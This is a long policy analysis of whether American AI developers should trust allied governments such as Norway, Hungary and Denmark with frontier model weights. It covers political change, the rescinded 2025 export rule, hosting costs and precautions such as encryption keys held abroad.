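A data centre usually outlasts the government that approved of it. Norway elects a parliament every four years, so a site that opens there at the end of 2026 and runs for twelve years will operate through the elections of 2029, 2033 and 2037. The United States will elect a president three times in the same period. A developer can judge how far it trusts the present governments, but it can only guess about their successors. Those successors will also inherit existing legal powers. In Britain, a Conservative government passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016, and a Labour government took over its powers in 2024. The possibility of political change is therefore a reason to count allies as threat actors, and it is a stronger reason the longer the weights stay valuable.

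### How long buildings, chips and models last

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a data centre's value over twelve years. Companies replace the chips and servers inside every three to six years as they wear out or become outdated, so an operator would need two to four sets over that period.

A model loses its advantage even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series, the same series as the Los Alamos copy, could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

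The price of reaching a benchmark score falls fastest when the score is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, so some of the early drop probably reflects profit margins. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold, after two years a new model could do the old one's work for a twenty-fifth of the price, and the building would still have ten years left.

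An ally that can buy cheap access to newer models has little reason to steal an old one. Price matters less to a government that fears losing access altogether, because it would compare the old model with whatever it could run without American permission. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, so after about a year the government could download something similar for free. A stolen copy is therefore most valuable in the months after the model's release. Much of the danger from an onward leak should fade at the same rate, unless the stolen model can do something harmful that open models can't, or developers stop releasing open models.

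### The chance of a serious break

Suppose that each year there is a 3 percent chance of a serious break with the host, meaning a quarrel or change of policy after which the developer would no longer trust it with weights. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one break in twelve years is

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31, or 31 percent.

| Assumed yearly chance of a break | Over one year | Over four years | Over twelve years |
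|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 3% | 3% | 11% | 31% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 46% |

Roughly, the one-year column shows the risk to a single model, the four-year column shows the risk during the life of one set of chips, and the twelve-year column shows the risk to the building.

A developer that keeps loading new models at the same site still faces the 31 percent risk, even if each model is soon outdated. But it can stop before loading the next one if relations are getting worse. If half of all breaks came with enough warning to remove the weights first, the yearly risk would fall to 1.5 percent and the twelve-year risk to about 17 percent.

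The 3 percent is an assumption, and recent history suggests a lower figure. Since 2014, perhaps three of NATO's roughly 30 non-US members have had what might count as a serious break. Turkey bought Russian air defences and lost its place in the F-35 programme in 2019, Hungary moved towards Russia, and Denmark faced American threats to take Greenland. Three cases in about 350 country-years is a little under 1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over twelve years.

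That count is tiny, and another person might reasonably count one case or six. The cases are also linked, because one American president can quarrel with several allies at once. A developer that spreads its weights over five allied countries depends less on any one host's elections, but American elections can still affect all five hosts.

### What a developer can take back

If a developer controls the machines, it can delete its weights from a foreign site within hours and stop sending new models there. It can't move the building or the grid connection, and a replacement site would take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost. The owner could in principle ship that equipment home, but a hostile host government might not allow it.

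Withdrawing would also be expensive. At current prices, a 100 MW site full of recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A company that would lose that income if the site stood empty may be slow to decide that relations have become bad enough to leave. A developer that rents its capacity has no building to sell, but it may have signed a lease for several years. The developer could keep using the site for older models, which would save some of the income and put less at risk.

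None of this helps with a copy the host already has, so the argument from time is stronger against giving an ally its own copy than against running a model on the ally's territory. A developer can review its decision to run a model there every few months, but it decides to hand over a copy only once.

### Hungary before and after the 2026 election

Hungary remained a member of both the EU and NATO while its politics changed a great deal under Viktor Orbán, who governed from 2010 until he lost the election of 12 April 2026. Népszava's *Taking Stock* (2026), written by a group of Hungarian diplomats and foreign-policy experts, describes how his government came to present the EU as an enemy and took an increasingly pro-Russian line.

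A developer that used NATO membership as its test of trust would have missed Hungary's drift under Orbán. Following the White House's opinion wouldn't have helped either, since Orbán was on good terms with Donald Trump. If the Hungarian government had held a copy of the weights, the main danger would have been a leak to Russia, and Hungary's European neighbours were more worried about its ties to Russia than Washington was. But the drift took more than a decade and happened in public, so a developer that followed the news from Hungary would have had years to remove a model.

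Hungary's return to the West was much faster. Euronews' *Nyugati nyitás* (2026) described a 180-degree turn in foreign policy by June, two months after Péter Magyar won the election. In August the new defence minister, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, announced that "Hungary is back", according to West's *Hungary’s New Government is 'All in on NATO'* (2026). By October, the EU had released part of $18.4 billion in frozen funds, according to Rojas's *Hungary EU Relations Thaw Under Magyar in 2026* (2026). The experts in Népszava think Hungary has returned to the West but needs to take further steps to change its foreign policy. In November Magyar promised to be constructive in talks on the EU budget but not to give way on Hungary's national interest, according to Euronews' *Magyar Péter* (2026).

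If Orbán's government had obtained a model in 2024 and passed it to Moscow, Russia would still have had it after Magyar's victory. But a developer that had listed Hungary as a threat actor in 2024 would have had good reason to reconsider by the end of 2026, so the case also counts against treating a country as a threat actor permanently.

### Greenland and American pressure on an ally

In the dispute over Greenland, the developer's home state, the United States, was the one that changed. Trump repeatedly called for the island, a semiautonomous territory of Denmark, to become part of the United States, and threatened for months to seize it. In December 2025 the FE, the Danish service that had once helped the NSA spy on European politicians, wrote in its annual outlook that the United States was using economic power, including the threat of high tariffs, to get its way, and that it no longer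 ruled out military force, even against allies.

The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. It allows the United States to expand its base at Pituffik and set up further defence areas, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). The agreement reaffirms Danish sovereignty and has no end date. Greenland's parliament approved it without opposition in early November. The Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 on 19 November, leaving only a formal notification to Washington before it could take effect, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

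The vote settled the legal question more than the political one. Denmark's foreign minister said the deal "removes all uncertainty" over the territory but warned that trust in the United States needed rebuilding, according to Bryant's *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US* (2026). Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, expected rebuilding trust to take time, according to Xinhua's *Danish, Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger* (2026).

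The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the threat from Russia* (2026), published two days after the signing, predicts more frequent Russian sabotage and cyberattacks, and a low but growing risk of a limited attack on a NATO country. It helps explain why the quarrel stayed within limits, since Denmark still needs American help against Russia. But because it is about Russia, it doesn't show whether the service has changed its mind about the United States. Jyllands-Posten's *Nato-chef bakker op om dansk vurdering af russiske trusler* (2026) reports that NATO countries plan to share more intelligence because of Russian attacks. NATO's commander in Europe, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, added that the United States would provide important but more limited capabilities, and that its troop numbers in Europe were not guaranteed.

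During the worst months, Danish ministers had more reason than ever to want leverage over American companies, or a model that Washington could not switch off. Nothing public suggests that they tried to get either. They negotiated, and the United States shifted its position. This is some of the best evidence that an ally will show restraint, because few allies will face a greater provocation, but it would be stronger if Denmark were known to have been able to obtain frontier weights.

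### Norway's steadier policy

Norway supports the case against counting allies as threat actors. In April 2021 a Conservative-led government signed an agreement giving American forces access to four Norwegian military sites. Labour took over that October and won parliament's consent to the same agreement in 2022. Norway's two main parties have both supported NATO membership for decades, so a change of government in Oslo is little reason to think weights held there are less safe.

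Denmark's unanimous vote is a similar sign. When every party that votes on a policy supports it, the next government is less likely to reverse it. When choosing a host, a developer could give this kind of agreement between parties more weight than the current prime minister's warmth towards the United States.

But a country's energy policy can be unstable even when its alliance policy is stable. Norway's Centre Party left the government in January 2025 in a dispute over EU energy rules, and electricity prices are a constant political issue. A future government might limit data centres' power use because voters want cheaper heating. That could hurt a developer badly without making Norway a threat to the developer's weights.

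### The view from allied capitals

Many officials in London or Copenhagen see the United States as the partner whose politics might change. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that when Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, allied users learned that they could lose a frontier model overnight. RUSI expected this to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty". A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission had published a package of technological sovereignty measures. Microsoft had already promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe.

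Even writers who want allies to stay close to Washington often have doubts about it. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written after the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts in early 2026, Leicht argued that the worst version of the United States would be a poor steward of very advanced AI, though he still considered the American project the best realistic bet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the worries in allied capitals "understandable" but think allies cannot do without American technology and capital.

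For an ally with these worries, a copy of the weights would be a kind of insurance. The copy would soon fall behind, so it would offer poor protection over ten years, but it might work well for the few months of a crisis, when the ally would otherwise have no frontier model at all. Whether an ally tries to get weights therefore depends partly on American conduct, which the developer doesn't control. When Washington cuts off foreign users to keep a model out of the wrong hands, it also gives friendly governments a reason to want their own copy.

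### Dependence as leverage

Brookings compares the leverage that host states may gain over American decisions with American dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. If the United States relied on training clusters abroad, it might have to take on new security commitments to defend them. Brookings considers the comparison imperfect because AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated as chip factories. It does not think the risks necessarily rule out foreign hosting.

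Leicht recommends to allies much the same leverage that Brookings warns Americans about. Like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, he compares hosts with OPEC's members, and he adds that a threat to take capacity offline would work even if the hosts had mostly used that capacity themselves. A host could also enforce a contract for access by shutting down a developer's data centre if the developer stopped providing its latest model. Leicht says a developer might accept this because any government can shut down a data centre on its own soil. A company that has recently fought with the Pentagon may also prefer to keep some of its computers outside the United States.

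This kind of leverage might make theft less likely, because a government that can enforce its access to a model has less need for a copy. In a serious dispute, however, the government might use the same leverage to demand the weights as a guarantee against being cut off, through a mix of legal authority and extortion.

A small host country has little power over the world market. At the 230 MW that OpenAI first planned, Narvik would account for about 0.2 percent of the 100 GW that AI data centres may draw by 2030. Norway could still do serious harm to a developer that served most of its European customers from Narvik.

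A host government's leverage also changes over time. In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company can demand good terms before it builds a mine, but the host can change them once the company has spent the money. Data centres fit this pattern only partly, because most of their cost is in equipment that lasts three to six years. The host's position is strongest just after new chips arrive. As the chips age, the operator loses less by leaving, and the host has to persuade it to buy the next set. A government that had threatened to shut the site down while the first set was in use might find nobody willing to pay for replacements.

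## Export rules that listed allies as trusted

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published an export rule that would have let developers send frontier weights to companies from 18 friendly countries and territories without a licence. Four months later, before anyone had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is still probably the most detailed public account of which allies the American government has been willing to trust with weights. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs most American export controls. Its usual concern is diversion, which means American technology passing from an approved buyer to a rival.

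### Which weights needed a licence

The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. That threshold comes from the control list entry, which has the legal force. The rule's introduction and a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, put it at more than 10²⁶, a difference unlikely to affect any real model.

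The rule counted a simple model's training operations as 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of training data. Each token takes about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens, since 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) is roughly 10²⁶. Fine-tuning counted towards the total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single closed model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and to train the model that produced it.

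The rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, because the bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, and the rule would have protected only the newest closed models.

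Every export of the remaining weights needed a licence, even to Britain or Canada. One passage in the introduction says officials would presume denial of every application, while another says they would presume approval for listed countries. Under the regulation itself, they would presume denial only when the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company is outside the listed countries.

American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a listed country, so a French engineer at an American laboratory could work with the weights without a licence.

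### The exception for 18 allies

The trusted-country list consisted of the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It included all of the Five Eyes but only 12 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States. It also included countries that have no defence treaty with the United States, such as Taiwan and Ireland, which is neutral.

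The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised "no restrictions" on chip sales to these 18 allies. That was a slight exaggeration, because buyers still had to certify that they would not transfer the chips to companies outside the list. The exception for model weights came with storage conditions.

The exception covered exports of weights to companies from listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) instead describes it as covering exports by those companies. A company that received weights under the exception could keep them almost anywhere except Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia.

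### Taking transfers through the rule

| Recipient | Where it would keep the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British company | Britain | No licence, if the site met the storage conditions |
| Gulf-owned company | Norway | Licence needed, with denial presumed |
| Polish company | Poland | Licence needed, with denial presumed |
| American company | Poland | No licence, if the site met the storage conditions |
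| Norwegian company | United Arab Emirates | No licence, if the site met the storage conditions |

Suppose an American developer had sent its newest model to a London company with a British parent. The exception would have lifted the worldwide licence requirement, because the company's headquarters and parent were both in a listed country. The regulation required a certificate only for chip exports. For weights, the developer had to keep records but didn't have to tell the bureau, so the US government might never have learned of the transfer.

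The exception might have covered a copy held by a government, because it applied to "entities", a word that could include a ministry. A separate exception in the same rule, for companies that make or store chips, was open only to private firms that no foreign government controlled, so the drafters knew how to exclude governments. If the London company later passed the weights to the British government, voluntarily or under a legal order, that would probably have counted as a second transfer. The first exception could have covered that transfer too, if the government's site was secure enough.

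The Gulf-owned company in Norway would have needed a licence, and officials would have started from a presumption of denial, because the introduction bars the exception for any recipient whose ultimate parent is outside the listed countries. This case is harder because the paragraph on weights is loosely worded. It covers companies that are based in a listed country "or" have their ultimate parent in one, so a subsidiary headquartered in Oslo might seem to qualify regardless of its owner. A Norwegian-owned company in the building next door could have received the same weights without a licence, although Norway's police and intelligence service would have had the same powers over both buildings.

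Poland is in both NATO and the EU but was not on the list, so a Polish company in Warsaw would have faced the same presumption of denial. An American developer could still have put its own weights in its own Warsaw data centre without a licence. The rule would therefore have kept frontier weights from Polish companies but done much less to keep them from the Polish government, which could have sent an order to the American site. A Norwegian company could likewise have put weights in its own site in the United Arab Emirates without a licence, and the Emirati government could have sent an order to that site. For weights, the list mainly tested the recipient's nationality, and the host state mattered only if it was under an arms embargo.

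Ownership of the building seems to have mattered even less, because under the exception, the owner of the weights counts as their final recipient. A subsidiary of a Singapore-registered company owns the site at Tydal in Norway, and Singapore was not on the list. But if the American laboratory there kept ownership of its weights, it would presumably have been the recipient and could have used the exception.

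### Weights that allies made themselves

The rule also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign company trained a closed model above the threshold using advanced chips subject to American export rules, the weights became subject to those rules too, wherever the company sent them. The bureau argued that a dangerous model made abroad with American technology is as risky as one made in the United States.

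In practice this would have applied to almost every frontier developer outside China, since nearly all of them use American-designed chips. A French company that trained such a model in France could have used the exception to send it to a German company, but would have needed an American licence to send it to a Polish one. France was listed as a trusted recipient, but its own companies' weights were under American control. A French official who wanted a model that didn't need American permission would have had to avoid American-designed chips as well as American weights.

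### How sites had to store weights

The storage conditions were due to take effect on 15 January 2026. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws, sets them out in full. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and an approved outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

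The weights had to stay on machines that no other organisation used. Operators had to limit each connection to the speed its normal work required. Any connection fast enough to carry the weights out within six months could be used only for a narrow service, such as taking prompts and returning answers. For a 2-terabyte model, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second.

These measures would hinder an allied spy as much as a Chinese one. The staff rules, however, barred anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country from entering the site unescorted, but not former officers of GCHQ or the Norwegian intelligence service. The operator also needed a general programme against insider threats, which could have detected an employee who was helping an allied service, but the rules did not require the operator to look for one.

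Only one condition came close to addressing the risk from a host government. It required operators to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". A host government is the party best placed to seize chips, but the condition didn't mention governments. Operators also had to analyse the "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary". An operator in Norway could have included the Norwegian state in that analysis, but could also have complied without doing so.

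### What qualified a country

The bureau said it listed countries whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose economies would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners. The rule doesn't explain how each country met or fell short of these criteria, so it's unclear why the bureau listed Spain but not Portugal.

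Officials described the aim in similar terms. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, wanted to keep the technology away from "foreign adversaries" while sharing its benefits with partners. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, stressed that the infrastructure for training frontier models would stay in the United States and closely allied countries. The bureau also acknowledged that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

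The bureau recognized that the listed countries also carried risk. In the rule's introduction, it warned that exporting advanced models to any country makes theft or diversion more likely, even when the recipient is an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls.

The tests did not cover whether a listed government might take the weights for itself. A government can enforce its export laws well and still have an intelligence service that steals from American companies. Among the allies in GAO's 1996 testimony, Country B stole American computer technology but might have passed both tests. Country E would probably have failed the first because its industrial security was lax. France was on the list even though GAO had reported on its spying in 1992.

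The list is good evidence that Washington trusted these 18 governments to guard technology against rivals, but only weak evidence that it trusted them not to steal it themselves or force its disclosure. Export controls decide who may receive something, and a government that plans to steal weights or compel their disclosure won't apply for a licence. The list therefore doesn't show that officials had considered theft by allies and dismissed it, and American agencies may well have worried about it in private.

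The trusted list left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits on some members and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish officials also objected.

Most of their complaints were about chips. A country off the list could normally receive the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027 (a total processing performance of 790 million in the bureau's units). It could double that by giving the US government security assurances, and companies that passed a separate vetting process could get more. The reaction still suggests how an ally might respond to appearing on a published list of threat actors, since these governments had only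 been left off a list of trusted countries.

### The rescission and the text that remains

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It planned to publish the formal rescission in the *Federal Register* and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. One of its reasons was that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by leaving them off the list of trusted allies and so giving them second-class status.

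The *Federal Register*'s online record of the rule shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) planned to rescind it, with an entry in its spring 2025 agenda for "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". But the exception for allies was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations on 7 August 2026, with no amendments since January 2025 (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). AGORA labels the rule "defunct", which is also fair because the government had said it would not enforce it.

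A developer with weights in Norway therefore had no enforced list of trusted countries to consult. It also had less legal certainty than a repeal would have given it, because an administration can more easily drop a promise not to enforce a rule than write a new rule.

### Withdrawing two models in June 2026

The Commerce Department next used export controls on frontier models on 12 June 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

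The January 2025 rule would not have restricted allied users in such a case. It controlled where weights were stored and who received them, but it put no new limits on using a model over the internet, even for customers in countries not on the list. The bureau listed among the rule's benefits that people around the world could use the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. In June 2026, allied users lost the use of the models. A British company in good standing could no longer send them a prompt, though it could have held a full copy of the weights under the earlier rule.

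The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the US government sees allied governments as possible thieves. It affected ordinary customers, and concern about the models' capabilities would explain it without any suspicion of the British or Norwegian governments. The withdrawal does show that being an ally no longer guaranteed access, which gave allied governments another reason to want their own models, as RUSI expected.

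### Whether allies are still a trusted class

No American rule now in force gives allies as a group the right to receive frontier weights. American policy still generally favours them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and software to allies and partners. But the administration has also made large agreements with countries that were never on the list. In May 2025, the month it announced the rescission, it backed a very large AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, whose companies would have faced a presumption of denial for weights under the Biden rule. Since then, a country's standing has seemed to depend more on its own agreement with Washington than on membership of an alliance.

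The main instrument for new models is a framework that the government has not published. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner argues in Lawfare that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, given what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. The administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

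Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the framework treats allies differently from other foreigners. A blanket ban on sharing new models with Britain seems unlikely, since OpenAI let the country's AI Security Institute test GPT-6 Astra.

The Biden list was crude, but a company or government could at least check whether it was listed and object if it wasn't. Today, a Norwegian official has no published criteria for judging whether the US government would let a developer give Norway a copy of its weights.

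## Conditions for placing weights in an allied country

Suppose an American developer rents a Norwegian data centre with 92 MW of power for its computers, the capacity Epoch AI projects for Narvik at the end of 2026. A British company owns the chips, and local technicians maintain them. The developer uses the site to answer European customers' prompts with a model it released six months ago. Later it wants to load its newest model as well, two months before release, so its researchers can run experiments at night, when many of the chips are idle.

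The Norwegian government has the same access in both cases, but the unreleased model is worth much more to a thief. The developer could trust all allies, defend against every state, or decide separately for each asset, workload and country.

### Trusting allies as a class

Several proposals rely heavily on trust in allies as a group, though nobody prominent seems to argue that an allied country is safe for any model without precautions. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends keeping the frontier of AI training in the United States "and its closest allies". It would make Britain and Australia trusted partners through AUKUS, their existing security pact with the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry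 out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for a wider coalition of democracies. They say the United States can't build enough data centres alone and shouldn't depend on the Gulf states, which have close ties to China and lie within range of Iranian drones. Allies could contribute electricity, land and capital, and a network spread over several countries would survive the loss of any one site. Under their proposal, members would get preferential access to American technology, on terms that could include shared security standards for data centres. Because their argument is mainly about staying ahead of authoritarian states, it gives a developer good reasons to build in Norway but doesn't help much in judging whether Norway might take the weights.

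These proposals also differ on which allies to trust. Norway was on the Biden administration's 2025 list, and a coalition of democracies would presumably include it, but it isn't among the six countries that CNAS picks for priority partnerships. Even within the Five Eyes, the *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* requires American intelligence agencies to apply standards for personnel, physical and technical security before they place officers from the other four countries in their secure rooms.

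Trusting allied countries as a class makes the policy easy for everyone to plan around. A developer signing a lease for several years wants to know which models it may load in the third year. But if Norway is on the list of trusted countries, the developer may place any model there, and the policy gives it no reason to keep its more valuable models at home.

### Defending against every state

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a policy of defending against every state. This draft standard, written for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, describes what a developer would need for RAND's top security level. It defines the main adversaries as the top-priority operations of "the world's most cyber-capable institutions". That includes any ally that could mount such an operation, although the definition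 doesn't single out allies.

Under the draft, the weights stay in an enclave, on a network with no outside connection. The rooms have no windows and follow American construction rules for the most sensitive intelligence. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

A network with no outside connection can't answer customers' prompts, so this policy would end the Norwegian site's original business. The draft is meant for developing, training and internally using models. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference buildings lets prompts in and answers out through devices that each pass data in only one direction, but its software is fixed and its connectivity is limited. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not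 for a general chatbot service.

The developer might accept such restrictions for its unreleased model, which only its own researchers need to use. For the six-month-old model, the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits.

### Deciding by asset, workload and country

Brookings is concerned about allies' laws and intelligence services but doesn't rule out foreign hosting. It argues for deciding case by case which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. Each decision would depend on the host's laws, alignment and security, on who owns and operates the site, and on which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy could fix.

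Brookings considers facilities that develop frontier models the riskiest, and it counts inference for research as development. The developer's night-time experiments would therefore put the Norwegian site in a riskier class, even though the chips would do much the same arithmetic as during the day. Brookings has not yet decided which combinations are acceptable. Its August paper, partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm, sets out the questions, and Brookings promises a framework over the following nine months.

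Others distinguish mainly by country. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends prioritising cloud services run by American companies when exporting to countries that are not close allies. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects data centres outside the West to be especially vulnerable. It is mainly concerned with China and Russia, so it distinguishes countries by how well they can keep rivals out rather than by what their own governments might do.

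Deals already differ in the workloads they support, but a more trusted ally doesn't always get a broader deal. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* contrasts OpenAI's projects in the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Emirati project was to have enough chips for almost any purpose, including training. The British plan had about 20,000 chips' worth of computing, set aside for particular uses such as public services. Britain is a much closer ally, but its deal was narrower, probably because the Emirates could offer more money and electricity.

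This flexibility is also the main weakness of deciding case by case. Officials who judge each site separately can give way to whoever lobbies hardest, and a host that doesn't know the criteria can't do much to meet them. The approach works better if the developer writes down its criteria before it signs a lease, because afterward it has a reason to defend the site.

### What it would cost to leave allies out

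Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay to a 100 MW American data centre would cost $550 million. If the cost rises in proportion to size, replacing the 92 MW Norwegian site with an American one that opened a year later would cost about $506 million. Under the same model, a three-month delay would cost about $178 million per 100 MW, or $164 million for this site.

Excluding allies causes a delay when the allied site is nearly finished, as at Narvik, or when no American site can get power. But a developer still choosing where to build might even save time by staying in the United States, where projects are usually faster than in Britain or Germany. Cheap electricity abroad makes less difference. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries for the World Bank and found that the cost of producing AI computing varies by only 12 to 20 percent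 between them, because chips make up most of the cost and their price is about the same everywhere.

The $550 million figure doesn't include the cost of a theft or the business a developer would lose from customers who need local computing, since the model uses the same revenue for every country. Norway isn't one of the ten countries in the model, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust its general trends more than any single number.

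The estimate is still useful for finding a break-even point. Suppose, using invented numbers, theft of the released model would cost the developer $2 billion and theft of the unreleased one would cost $20 billion.

| | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a theft | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of giving up the site | $506 million | $506 million |
| Break-even chance of theft over twelve years | 25% | 2.5% |
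| The same chance per year | 2.4% | 0.2% |

If the site held only the released model, giving up the site would make sense only if the chance of theft were above 2.4 percent a year. An ally with a strong domestic motive might reasonably be guessed to have a few percent chance of attempting theft each year. Norway's chance is probably lower because it has no large AI company that theft would help, so using the site for the released model looks sensible. For the unreleased model, the threshold is 0.2 percent a year, and nobody can be confident that the risk is below that.

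But the developer can use the Norwegian site to serve customers with older models and keep the newest model in Texas. It then loses only the use of chips that sit idle at night, which is worth far less than $506 million. The cost of delay is therefore a strong reason not to exclude allied sites altogether, but only a weak reason to send them the newest weights.

The break-even point is also based only on the developer's own losses. IAPS points out that private firms don't bear all the harm a breach does to national security or to their competitors, so they are likely to spend too little on preventing one. If outsiders would lose as much as the developer, both thresholds fall by half.

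### What each precaution can stop

A host government has physical control when it can enter the building and handle the machines, whether or not the developer agrees.

| Precaution | Route it blocks | Does it work against a host with physical control? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest weights at home | All routes through the foreign site | Yes, for those weights |
| Run only released models abroad | None, but a thief gets less | Partly |
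| Hold encryption keys outside the host state | Theft of stored copies, and orders to local staff for keys | Yes for stored copies, no for a running model |
| Use hardware that keeps weights encrypted | Copying by the operator's staff or software | It makes copying harder but may not prevent it |
| Limit outbound data | Theft over the network | No, if someone can carry out a drive |
| Vet staff | Recruitment by spies | No |
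| Sign an agreement between governments | Lawful access and onward transfer | Only while the host keeps its word |

**Newest and released models.** Keeping the newest weights at home is the most reliable precaution, though spies can still target them there, and the EU can demand access to a model on its market wherever the weights are. Running only released models abroad is a less precise safeguard than it seems, because release doesn't change the weights. It does give an ally less reason to steal them, since the ally can now buy access to the model.

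A model's age may be a better test than whether it has been released. The developer could serve a new model to Europeans from the United States for its first six months and then move it to Norway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the extra delay from serving a model at that distance insignificant for most current uses. The developer could also send a weaker version abroad. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that American policy will move towards "capability tiering", in which partner countries get different versions of the same system. That prediction is about access to models, but using a weaker version would also reduce the loss if someone copied the weights.

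The gap between released and unreleased models may grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect much of a frontier model's value to come from automating its developer's own research, more than from serving customers. Such a developer might keep its best model private for a long time, and a copy of the weights would then give an ally capabilities it couldn't buy.

**Keys and protected hardware.** Holding the keys abroad works best with confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a chip that the rest of the machine can't read. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists its three main parts: encrypted memory, restricted input and output channels, and attestation, which lets a chip prove what software it is running.

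At the Norwegian site, this would work as follows. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a machine starts, the chip records which software it is loading and signs the record with that key. A server in California checks the signature and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its protected area. If a technician has added a program that copies the weights, the record doesn't match the approved software and the server doesn't send the key. If relations with Norway get worse, the developer can also stop sending keys, and the site can't load the model after the next restart.

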